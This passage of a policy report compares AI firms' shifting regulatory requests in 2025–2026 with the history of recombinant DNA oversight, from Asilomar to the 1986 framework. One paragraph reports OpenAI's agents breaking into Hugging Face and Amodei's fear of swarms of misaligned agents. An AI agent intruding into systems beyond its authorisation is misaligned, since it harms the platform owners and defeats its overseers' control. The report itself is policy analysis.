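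These are subsidies, which lower a company's costs. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, and a federal guarantee cuts the interest rate from 8 per cent to 5. The company saves $300 million a year, and taxpayers take the loss if the company defaults. Scientists may later use the building, but the guarantee doesn't commission any research. Subsidies therefore don't belong on the five-step scale, and counting them as research funding would make the companies look far keener on research than they were.

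OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on 5 November that a federal backstop could make financing cheaper. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no bailout, and Friar backed away from her remark within hours. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said that the letter was about the wider industry and that any discussion of guarantees concerned chip factories. That may fairly describe the company's own negotiations, but OpenAI was planning some of the largest data centres in the country and would clearly have benefited from the programmes it described.

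### Research in the AI Action Plan

The White House had published its conclusions in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. It proposed more than 90 actions, mostly to speed up AI development and data centre construction. Some were risk research. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme on understanding how models work, controlling them and making them resistant to attack, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would also evaluate models for national security risks. Other actions supported development research, for example by building scientific datasets and giving academics more access to computing.

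The plan did not set budgets for any of this or tie the findings to a later decision about rules. It told agencies to consider a state's AI laws when handing out federal money for AI, and to avoid funding states whose rules were too burdensome. So OpenAI got part of what it had asked for in March. But Trump had promised deregulation before OpenAI sent its letter, so the letter can't explain much of the plan.

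### Three attempts at preemption

House Republicans had already tried to go further. In May 2025 they passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting a federal safety rule in their place. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to accept the ban. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, after governors and legislators of both parties had objected.

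Supporters of preemption failed again that autumn when they tried to attach it to a defence bill, and in December Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order. Such an order can't override state law by itself, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) called the strategy's execution "still incomplete" in May 2026.

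The third attempt offered federal requirements for large developers in exchange for limits on state laws. Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released it as a draft bill on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups opposed it.

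At the same time, the White House was discussing a different bargain with Congress, in which it would support a child-safety law in return for limits on some state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) noted that a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI during those talks. A broad preemption law could take away some state powers of this kind.

Preemption is a separate question from how strong a rule is, and the companies combine the two differently. Anthropic accepts preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only for the subjects that law covers. Google wants the federal government to lead on national security. OpenAI has moved furthest since March 2025. It now encourages states to pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt, which it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*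 recommends that those laws share requirements for a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, all of which SB 1047 would have required.

### Campaign money

Meanwhile, people and companies in the industry were spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light national rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others. Goldman reports that Brockman was the biggest donor and that people regard Lehane as a force behind the effort. One of its main targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups for state elections.

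In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, though the company says its donations cannot be used to influence federal elections.

OpenAI did not fund Leading the Future, but its president, Brockman, did so with his own money, which he can spend as he likes. By June 2026 OpenAI was publicly supporting the RAISE Act, after the group had attacked the Act's author.

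### OpenAI's April 2026 paper

In January 2026 OpenAI's Lehane sent midterm candidates a list of ideas that included free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of productivity gains (Jones 2026, *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*). Neither of these proposals would regulate AI models. OpenAI published a longer paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on 6 April.

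OpenAI's 13-page paper suggests some binding rules, namely audits of frontier models, incident reporting and restrictions on how governments use AI, so it reaches at least step 3. It also suggests higher taxes on capital, which would be binding but are not rules about AI safety. Other proposals, such as a public wealth fund, wider access to AI and public support for safety work, would mainly move or spend public money. Shorter working weeks fit neither category. OpenAI presented all of these proposals as a starting point for discussion, not as final recommendations.

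OpenAI's critics doubted that the company would work for any of these proposals. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, thought the ideas would need a major political effort to succeed, and called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Tech Policy Press compared the paper with SB 1047 and found audits, incident reporting and wider access to computing in both. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of the ideas at the Insight Forums in 2023 and had kept handwritten notes.

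Others were more welcoming. Feliz herself credited OpenAI with putting the ideas on paper. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank took the paper seriously as a way to set an agenda, but warned that the company with the most at stake should not also have the final say. Even Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, called the paper "a real improvement" and liked its suggestions on audits. He hoped it would lead OpenAI's executives to stop attacking politicians who wanted the same things.

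OpenAI's conduct that spring partly supported the critics' view. The company backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for serious harm if they had not caused it recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. Amodei later wrote that obeying AI rules should not protect a company from liability.

### The companies' requests in 2026

By June the requests were getting stronger. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January Amodei still thought transparency laws were the right place to start. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called transparency "no longer sufficient" and asked for government to have the power to block or deter dangerous releases, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion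 in research spending.

This proposal falls between steps 4 and 5. A developer would not need to wait for a licence, but an official could stop a release. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California not to penalise companies before harm occurred, and now it wanted the federal government to be able to intervene before a model went on sale.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 3 June. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* lists its elements, including risk evaluations, independent audits, whistleblower protection and security requirements for models. The most capable models would have to go through federal testing before release, but the testers could only recommend changes. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026) reported that Altman asked lawmakers for testing money in place of approvals. Because the tests would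 be compulsory and sit alongside binding standards, the blueprint scores 4, two steps above OpenAI's request of the previous year, although Altman's message sounds like another retreat from regulation to research.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision and compares it to the body that polices American stockbrokers, which writes binding rules for its members. Industry representatives would share the board with independent directors. Before a major release, a company would attest that it had followed its own safety framework. Auditors would at first check only whether it had done so, and would send their reports to the regulator in confidence.

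It is unclear how much of this Google wants to be compulsory. Walker (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called the audits "independent, voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, which introduced the same paper. The plan could start at step 2, and it reaches step 4 if the regulator can enforce its rules.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the published positions of five companies. It had to use Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan, so Microsoft's score of 5 may not describe what the company wants now. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. He proposed that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

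| Date | Company | Main request | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Licences from a new agency | 5 |
| May 2023 | Microsoft | Licences for models and data centres | 5 |
| July–August 2024 | OpenAI | Federal bills on testing and research; no SB 1047 | 2 |
| July–August 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047 with weaker enforcement | 4 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary federal partnership; protection from state laws | 2 |
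| September 2025 | Anthropic | SB 53 | 3 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Government power to block dangerous releases | 4 to 5 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory federal tests and audits, with no power to block | 4 |
| June 2026 | Google | Industry-funded regulator under federal supervision | 2 rising to 4 |
| 2026 | Meta | Cooperation with government during training | 2 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national safety rules | 4 |
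| November 2026 | Anthropic | Limits on the speed of AI development, besides tests and audits | 4 to 5 |

OpenAI's requests fell and then rose, and Anthropic's have risen since 2025. None of the five companies made research funding a main request in 2026.

### Why they changed position

On 9 September, OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory rules and endorsed four Californian bills, on subjects including AI auditors and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to support some of the bills. Lehane attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities" and said AI was already speeding up the research that produces new AI. He also argued that people would not adopt a technology they did not trust, which is close to what Musk told Hassabis in 2015.

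OpenAI was also under pressure that week. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and Senator Hawley had just opened an investigation. This pressure may explain the tone and timing of Lehane's post, but not the June blueprint, which came out before the break-in and already called for compulsory tests. By June, though, California and New York already had disclosure laws that OpenAI had to obey, so a similar federal law would have added less to its obligations than it would have in 2024.

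In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the same acceleration and the same break-in had convinced him to slow down. He thought a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. The argument is coherent, and it makes risk research a reason for a rule, because a speed limit would give researchers time to use what they learn.

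In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A leader gains if everyone slows down together. But Amodei has also asked for a regulator that could stop his own company's releases, which could cost Anthropic its lead.

### Washington's answer

In mid-September, Trump dismissed the calls for limits as a "conspiracy" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). On 29 September he invited the companies to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its recommendations: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally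 binding", but it is voluntary and so falls at step 2.

In this case, a request for regulation became weaker as it passed through government, over an unusually short period. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules on 9 September, and Amodei published his plan a few days later. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The companies signed the accord, and it was close to what Zuckerberg wanted for Meta. But the president had publicly opposed binding rules before they arrived, so he is more likely than the companies to have weakened the request.

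Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than the companies. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban, like the moratorium the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, is stricter than anything on the five-step scale. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

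The two sides are closer on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In November Casar made banning it a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's outline for a law that month included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Lehane had written that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. Amodei also wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed.

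Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, although AI did not seem to decide many races. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before. Lehane had urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but by early December Congress had not passed a frontier safety law. Any bill the new Congress passes will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

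## Recombinant DNA: research guidelines in place of a national commission, 1974 to 1986

Forty years before Altman's post, molecular biologists asked for limits on their own work. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, such as a virus and a bacterium. A living cell that receives the new DNA copies it each time the cell divides and may also make the proteins the DNA codes for.

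In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from bacteria. He planned to put the result into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Time's *Doomsday* describes the fear that the altered bacteria might plant "a slow-ticking cancer time bomb" there. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Berg that June to object. Berg consulted colleagues, some of whom were also uneasy, and indefinitely postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

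Berg then arranged a conference on virus hazards, held in January 1973 at Asilomar in California. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine given to several million people. The experts found no sign of a change in cancer rates, though they thought a fuller study would be needed. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) quotes an exchange about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths among researchers might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work.

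### The pause and the Asilomar conference

By 1973 Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford had made the technique much easier. Their enzyme left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, which would join to any other DNA cut the same way. After Boyer described the work at a meeting that June, the scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy asked Berg for help.

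Berg's committee published its answer in July 1974. It made four requests:

- scientists everywhere should voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment, those giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins and those using DNA from animal viruses
- they should think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria
- the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, should set up a committee to study the hazards, find ways to contain them and write guidelines
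- scientists should meet internationally early in 1975

The committee addressed only its third request to government, asking for risk research (step 1) and guidelines without legal force (step 2). It did not ask for a statute or a regulator. If recombinant DNA is a case of regulation giving way to research, the scientists were not the first to ask for that regulation.

About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests. A few worked for companies, including Merck, General Electric and the drug maker Searle, but nobody attended on behalf of an organisation. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely without the public, but the conference did not formally discuss it.

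Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Maxine Singer of the NIH asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prizewinner from Stanford, worried about the proposals "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained that laboratories could face lawsuits, and one suggested that the US labour secretary might have the final say over their rules. According to Fredrickson, the warnings made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

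The wish to keep control was one reason for the agreement, as contemporaries recorded. Fear of the hazard was another, since the same people had stopped their own experiments before anyone in government asked them to. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and on the last morning only four or five people voted against it. Cohen, one of them, complained that he could not support something without seeing its wording.

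*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes the agreement as two principles. Containment should be part of an experiment's design, and it should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### How the NIH guidelines worked

The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They relied on physical containment to keep organisms inside the laboratory and on biological containment, the use of organisms that would die if they got out.

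| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary open bench and good technique |
| P2 | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that produced a lot of spray |
| P3 | Air flowing inwards from the corridor, and safety cabinets for most work |
| P4 | A sealed facility with airlocks, like those for the most dangerous germs |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, known as K-12 |
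| EK2 | A weakened strain, with at most one cell in 100 million surviving outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals or people had confirmed |

Cloning random pieces of frog DNA generally required P2 and EK2, and mouse DNA required P3 and EK2. Monkey DNA, which seemed more likely to carry viruses that could infect people, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, on the reasoning that a more thoroughly disabled bacterium (EK3) could make up for a less secure room (P3). The guidelines also prohibited some work outright, including experiments with genes for potent toxins, deliberate release into the environment and, with some exceptions, batches of more than ten litres.

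These levels were informed guesses. Nobody had measured how much more dangerous monkey DNA was than frog DNA, and the guidelines often restricted the experiments that might have settled such questions. They did at least let scientists collect evidence while taking precautions, and the NIH could revise the guidelines without going back to Congress.

A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, so for grant holders they worked much like binding standards (step 4). The guidelines were voluntary for a company with no federal money (step 2), which could do the same experiments on an open bench without breaking any federal rule written for recombinant DNA.

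The NIH knew before it issued the guidelines that they would not cover privately funded research. Some speakers had warned of this at a public hearing earlier in 1976, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. The biologist Roy Curtiss, who was helping to develop a weakened *E. coli*, pointed out that people might see researchers as having a vested interest in the rules and urged the NIH to consult more widely. The final version nevertheless followed the scientific experts' recommendations closely.

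Enforcement was weak even inside the universities. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned the rat insulin gene with a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and began again with an approved carrier, but the NIH learned what had happened only after a journalist from *Science* telephoned. The official who administered the guidelines had a staff of one. That same year, Boyer's UCSF laboratory got bacteria to make a small human hormone, somatostatin. The laboratory had not sent the NIH a memorandum about the experiment, because the new company Genentech had paid for it.

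### The 1977 bills

The strongest early proposal came from inside the government. Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, also chaired a committee of federal agencies that considered how to extend the guidelines to everyone. In his *Summary Statement* to a Senate subcommittee (1977), he reported that the committee's lawyers had examined the laws on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous transport and communicable disease, and had found that no law or combination of laws would clearly cover all recombinant DNA work.

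In March 1977 the committee therefore recommended a new statute that would require every project to be registered and every facility to be licensed by the NIH's parent department, Health, Education and Welfare. The rules would cover industrial production as well as research, because the boundary between the two was unclear. The recommendation scores 5 on the five-step scale.

Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted to go further. He had objected to Asilomar because the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. His first bill, in 1975, would only have created a commission to study scientific breakthroughs. In 1977 he proposed transferring control from the research funders to an independent 11-member national commission appointed by the president.

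Six of the 11 members had to be people who had never worked professionally as biologists, Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories*. The commission would license laboratories, send inspectors, revoke licences and impose fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. States and cities could set stricter rules. In the House, Paul Rogers of Florida sponsored a bill that kept the power in the health department and was more favorable to letting federal rules override state and local ones.

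A Senate committee approved Kennedy's bill in the summer, but he withdrew his support in September, citing new evidence that the risks were lower than people had thought. By early 1978 the leading House bill proposed only to make the NIH standards binding on everyone for two years while a commission studied the long-term question, and Congress would then decide what to do. Fredrickson endorsed it. None of the 16 bills that members introduced became law.

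| Date | Proposal or rule | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists ask the NIH for risk research and guidelines | 2 |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines | 4 for grant holders, 2 for others |
| March 1977 | Federal committee proposes registration and licences | 5 |
| April 1977 | Kennedy proposes a national commission with licences | 5 |
| Early 1978 | House bill extends NIH standards to everyone for two years, with a study | 4 |
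| 1980 | NIH scheme for voluntary compliance by companies | 2 |

In this case, the request softened as it passed through government. Congress rejected even the 1978 bill, which resembles the exchange of regulation for research described at the start of this report but paired its study with a binding rule and a date for a decision.

### Scientists, companies and city councils

Scientists led the opposition. Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, argued that in four years of experiments, bacteria's ability to cause disease had either stayed the same or fallen. In *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, Fields reports that Halvorson also complained that the bill gave lay people too much authority. Under the bill, a third of each local safety committee would have been non-biologists with no connection to the institution. Sullivan described a broader fear that control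 would pass to political appointees who could not understand the issues. Some signers of the 1974 letter drafted a statement saying that the evidence since then had greatly changed their view of the risk and that the bills would obstruct basic research.

Not all of them opposed legislation. Halvorson supported a narrower law. Fredrickson doubted that statutes could govern laboratory science and did not want the NIH to become a regulatory agency. But after senators questioned him about the UCSF affair in November 1977, he privately concluded that the country needed a mild federal law overriding state and local rules within six months, or it would have to give up on self-regulation. The lobbying worked mainly against a strong commission. The more modest bill then lost urgency and ran out of time.

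Drug companies could accept national rules, but they wanted the same rules everywhere and protection for their trade secrets. A company that had to describe an experiment to a public committee might reveal a product to its competitors or hurt its chances of getting a patent. An early version of Kennedy's bill had a section protecting such information, and the Justice Department and the president of the National Academy of Sciences had also called for confidentiality. The evidence that academic scientists stopped the commission is much stronger than the evidence that companies did, since the commercial industry was still very small.

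Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research while Congress was still debating legislation. Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, and in the summer of 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci held heated public hearings about it. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, he spoke, inaccurately, of breeding "Frankensteins" there. The city council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier work and appointed a board of residents, most with no training in biology, to study it. After months of testimony, the board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made these terms law in February 1977.

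The Cambridge ordinance was binding, unlike the federal guidelines, and applied no matter who paid for the research. The board's conclusions were close to those of the NIH, which weakens the argument that lay people could not make sensible decisions about the subject. But a university with collaborators in several cities had reason to dread a separate inquiry in each. On 8 April 1977 a geneticist at Stanford University Medical Center (1977) complained to Kennedy that his bill had dropped or drastically cut federal preemption. He argued that if every locality reopened the debate, nobody would know what standard of safety was reasonable. Harvard's administrators also lobbied for a federal override, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, although some of its professors supported local control.

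The question of whether a federal law should preempt local rules divided the people who might otherwise have passed one. Kennedy wanted to leave cities free to be stricter, while many universities and companies wanted a statute mainly to prevent that. Under Kennedy's bill, researchers could expect both federal licences and local ordinances, whereas without a bill they kept the familiar NIH guidelines and dealt with a handful of local governments.

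### What the risk research found

In June 1977 about 50 specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether *E. coli* K-12 could accidentally become an epidemic germ. Laboratories had grown K-12 since the 1920s. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. Researchers had also tried to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from harmful strains, and had largely failed. This suggested that a bacterium needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, and that one inserted gene would be very unlikely to supply them.

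The next month the chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. They were less sure whether K-12 might pass the inserted DNA to tougher bacteria in the gut or sewage. Some participants objected that people were treating a narrow finding as a general assurance. Participants at Asilomar had already heard some of the reassuring evidence on K-12, so Falmouth was influential partly because of its timing and its choice of experts, who knew more about disease than most molecular biologists did.

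Cohen and his colleague Shing Chang made a different argument. They put DNA fragments, some of them from mice, into living *E. coli* that made the sticky-end enzyme. The bacteria cut and joined the pieces much as a scientist would in a test tube. Cohen concluded that recombinant molecules made with this enzyme were examples of something that could happen in nature, and so were less novel than people feared.

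Cohen sent the manuscript to Fredrickson in September 1977, two months before it was published, and it circulated in Congress. Kennedy cited the work when he withdrew his support for his bill. But Chang and Cohen had treated the bacteria with a chemical to make them take up the mouse DNA. They showed that bacteria could join the DNA, but did not measure how often this happened outside a laboratory. A combination that occurs naturally can also still be dangerous. Their result was good evidence against the claim that the technique crossed an absolute barrier between species, but much weaker evidence about the hazard of any particular experiment.

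Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested a hazard directly, using polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours in hamsters, so that they could detect even a small risk. They first had to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles. Between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram still infected half of the mice. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, were not infected.

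The team then inserted the viral DNA into carrier DNA and grew it in weakened *E. coli* inside a P4 facility. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then later tested the mice for antibodies, a sign of infection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. As a check, the researchers cut the viral DNA back out and injected it into mice. It infected them, which showed that growing it in bacteria had not damaged it.

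In a less reassuring result, injections of a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA, joined end to end, could infect mice. A mouse cell can cut one complete viral circle out of the double copy. The infection was far less efficient than with polyoma itself, and feeding the carrier to mice did not infect them. Most people took this as support for the view that cloning a virus in bacteria made it less dangerous. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied that bacteria do not normally carry polyoma, so even an inefficient infection showed a new route of infection.

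The experiment was well designed to answer the question that had troubled Pollack in 1971, but it tested only one virus and one species of bacterium. It could not show whether a bacterium with a new toxin gene would be dangerous.

### Whether the rules changed before the evidence arrived

| Date | Evidence | NIH controls |
|---|---|---|
| June 1977 | Falmouth workshop | |
| September 1977 | Chang and Cohen's manuscript circulates | First proposal to relax the guidelines |
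| May 1978 | Falmouth papers published | |
| December 1978 | | Relaxed guidelines issued, in force from January 1979 |
| March 1979 | Polyoma results in mice published | |
| September 1979 | Polyoma tumour tests in hamsters published | |
| January 1980 | | Most K-12 experiments allowed at P1 |

The NIH proposed to relax its rules after Falmouth but before most people could read the Falmouth papers. The relaxed rules took effect two months before the polyoma results appeared in print, though NIH officials may have heard the results earlier because their own colleagues had done the work. The larger relaxation for K-12 in 1980 came after both the Falmouth papers and the polyoma results were published. Fredrickson's statement that the Asilomar controls were not substantively relaxed until the end of 1978 is therefore right about the rules. But Kennedy had abandoned his bill more than a year earlier,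 based on a workshop summary and an unpublished manuscript.

### Whether the consensus was political

The historian Susan Wright used transcripts of meetings where the scientists planned the risk research to argue that they reached their consensus partly for political reasons. Grist quotes one participant who said that testing known pathogens would be politically wrong "even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and thought they had to consider both because so much science was at stake. The scientists wanted an experiment that would make a good story in the *New York Times*.

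This is strong evidence because the speakers were not addressing the public. It shows that they considered how a result would look when they chose which experiment to do. It does not show that they falsified a result, or that a harsher test would have found an epidemic germ. Grist also alleges that some weakened bacteria gave test animals tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The team did publish its hamster tumour tests in *Science* in September 1979, so the charge of suppression is at least too broad. Grist's criticism of the claim, made at a 1979 NIH press conference, that this form of research was "perfectly safe" is better supported, because tests with one virus could not prove that.

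Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar who had sat on the Cambridge citizens' board, made a related argument in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). He thought the scientists had narrowed a wide public debate to technical questions that they were best placed to answer, such as whether K-12 could start an epidemic. This left out who should decide what research to do and how companies would use it. A favourable answer about the risk of an epidemic then served as a reason to drop those questions.

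The scientists' best reply is the safety record that followed. By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA "had proven to be generally safe", according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, and Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. Laboratories worldwide have used the technique for half a century without a known epidemic from it. If Congress had created Kennedy's commission, the commission might have spent years licensing harmless experiments and delayed medicines such as insulin made in bacteria.

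That record vindicates the scientists' estimate of the risk from ordinary laboratory work. But much of the early work was done in weakened bacteria under the guidelines, so the record can't show what would have happened without them. The good outcome also doesn't show that the people who relaxed the rules had enough evidence at the time. Fredrickson thought it unfair to use later knowledge either to praise Asilomar or to fault it. The scientists could have settled the question correctly even if Wright is right about how they settled it.

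### Voluntary compliance and the 1986 framework

The gap for companies mattered more as the industry grew. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living, modified bacterium, and Genentech sold its first shares to the public. That year the NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme under which they could submit plans for review and have their trade secrets protected. Many companies took part, including Eli Lilly, which sought approval to grow insulin-producing bacteria in batches far above ten litres.

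Companies had several reasons to comply. A firm that ignored the national standard and then had an accident would have had a weak defense in court, and the accident might have revived demand for a statute. Cities such as Cambridge could impose their own rules, and drug companies would eventually need federal approval for their products. Compliance with the voluntary scheme is therefore weak evidence of how companies would behave without these pressures. By then the rules were also becoming easier to follow. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how the NIH passed more decisions to local committees and exempted many experiments from review.

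Attention moved to releasing modified organisms outdoors, which the 1976 guidelines had banned. Steven Lindow, a plant scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had removed a gene from a bacterium that helps frost form on leaves, and he wanted to spray the altered version on crops. The NIH approved a field test in 1983. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects, and a federal judge stopped the test in May 1984. The order applied to the NIH and the university. A company planning a similar test without federal money would not have needed the NIH's approval.

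The Reagan administration responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework divided the products of biotechnology among agencies that already regulated similar products, without creating a new statute or agency. The FDA took drugs and food, the Agriculture Department took plants that might spread pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and certain microbes. The agencies were meant to judge a product by its characteristics and use, regardless of the technique used to make it.

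For many products this brought binding rules. Nobody could sell a genetically engineered drug without FDA approval (step 5), or test a modified pesticide outdoors without satisfying the EPA. Advanced Genetic Sciences, which had its own version of the frost bacterium, injected it into trees on its roof in Oakland before it had permission to test outdoors. In 1986 the EPA suspended the company's permit and fined it $20,000. The NIH could not have imposed such penalties on a company with no grants. The authorised test took place on strawberries in California in April 1987.

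Ten years earlier, Fredrickson's lawyers had found that existing laws could not clearly cover all recombinant DNA work. The framework did not contradict this finding, because it dealt mainly with products and left contained laboratory research to the NIH guidelines. Agencies also quarrelled over their roles. By 1990 the EPA had said it would not attend meetings of their coordinating committee until the committee was reformed.

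Genetically modified crops exposed the weaknesses of relying on old laws. In 1992 the FDA decided that most foods from these crops needed no approval before sale, and invited developers to consult it voluntarily. In 2001 it proposed making developers notify it, but it never finished the rule. In 2000 campaigners found taco shells containing traces of StarLink, a maize that the EPA had approved only for animals, and recalls spread through the food industry. The EPA's restriction was binding, but it depended on farmers and grain merchants keeping StarLink apart from maize meant for people.

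The Agriculture Department's authority came from a law on plant pests, so whether it could regulate a crop could depend on how the new gene was inserted. Developers often used a plant-infecting bacterium to carry the gene, and that brought the crop under the department's rules. In 2011 the department decided that it could not regulate a weedkiller-resistant grass from the Scotts company, because Scotts had fired the gene into the cells on metal particles and used no DNA from plant pests. The grass would have behaved in much the same way with either method. A statute written for genetic engineering could have avoided this inconsistency, although one written in 1977 would probably have concentrated on laboratories and left out crops.

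### Risky biological research in 2025 and 2026

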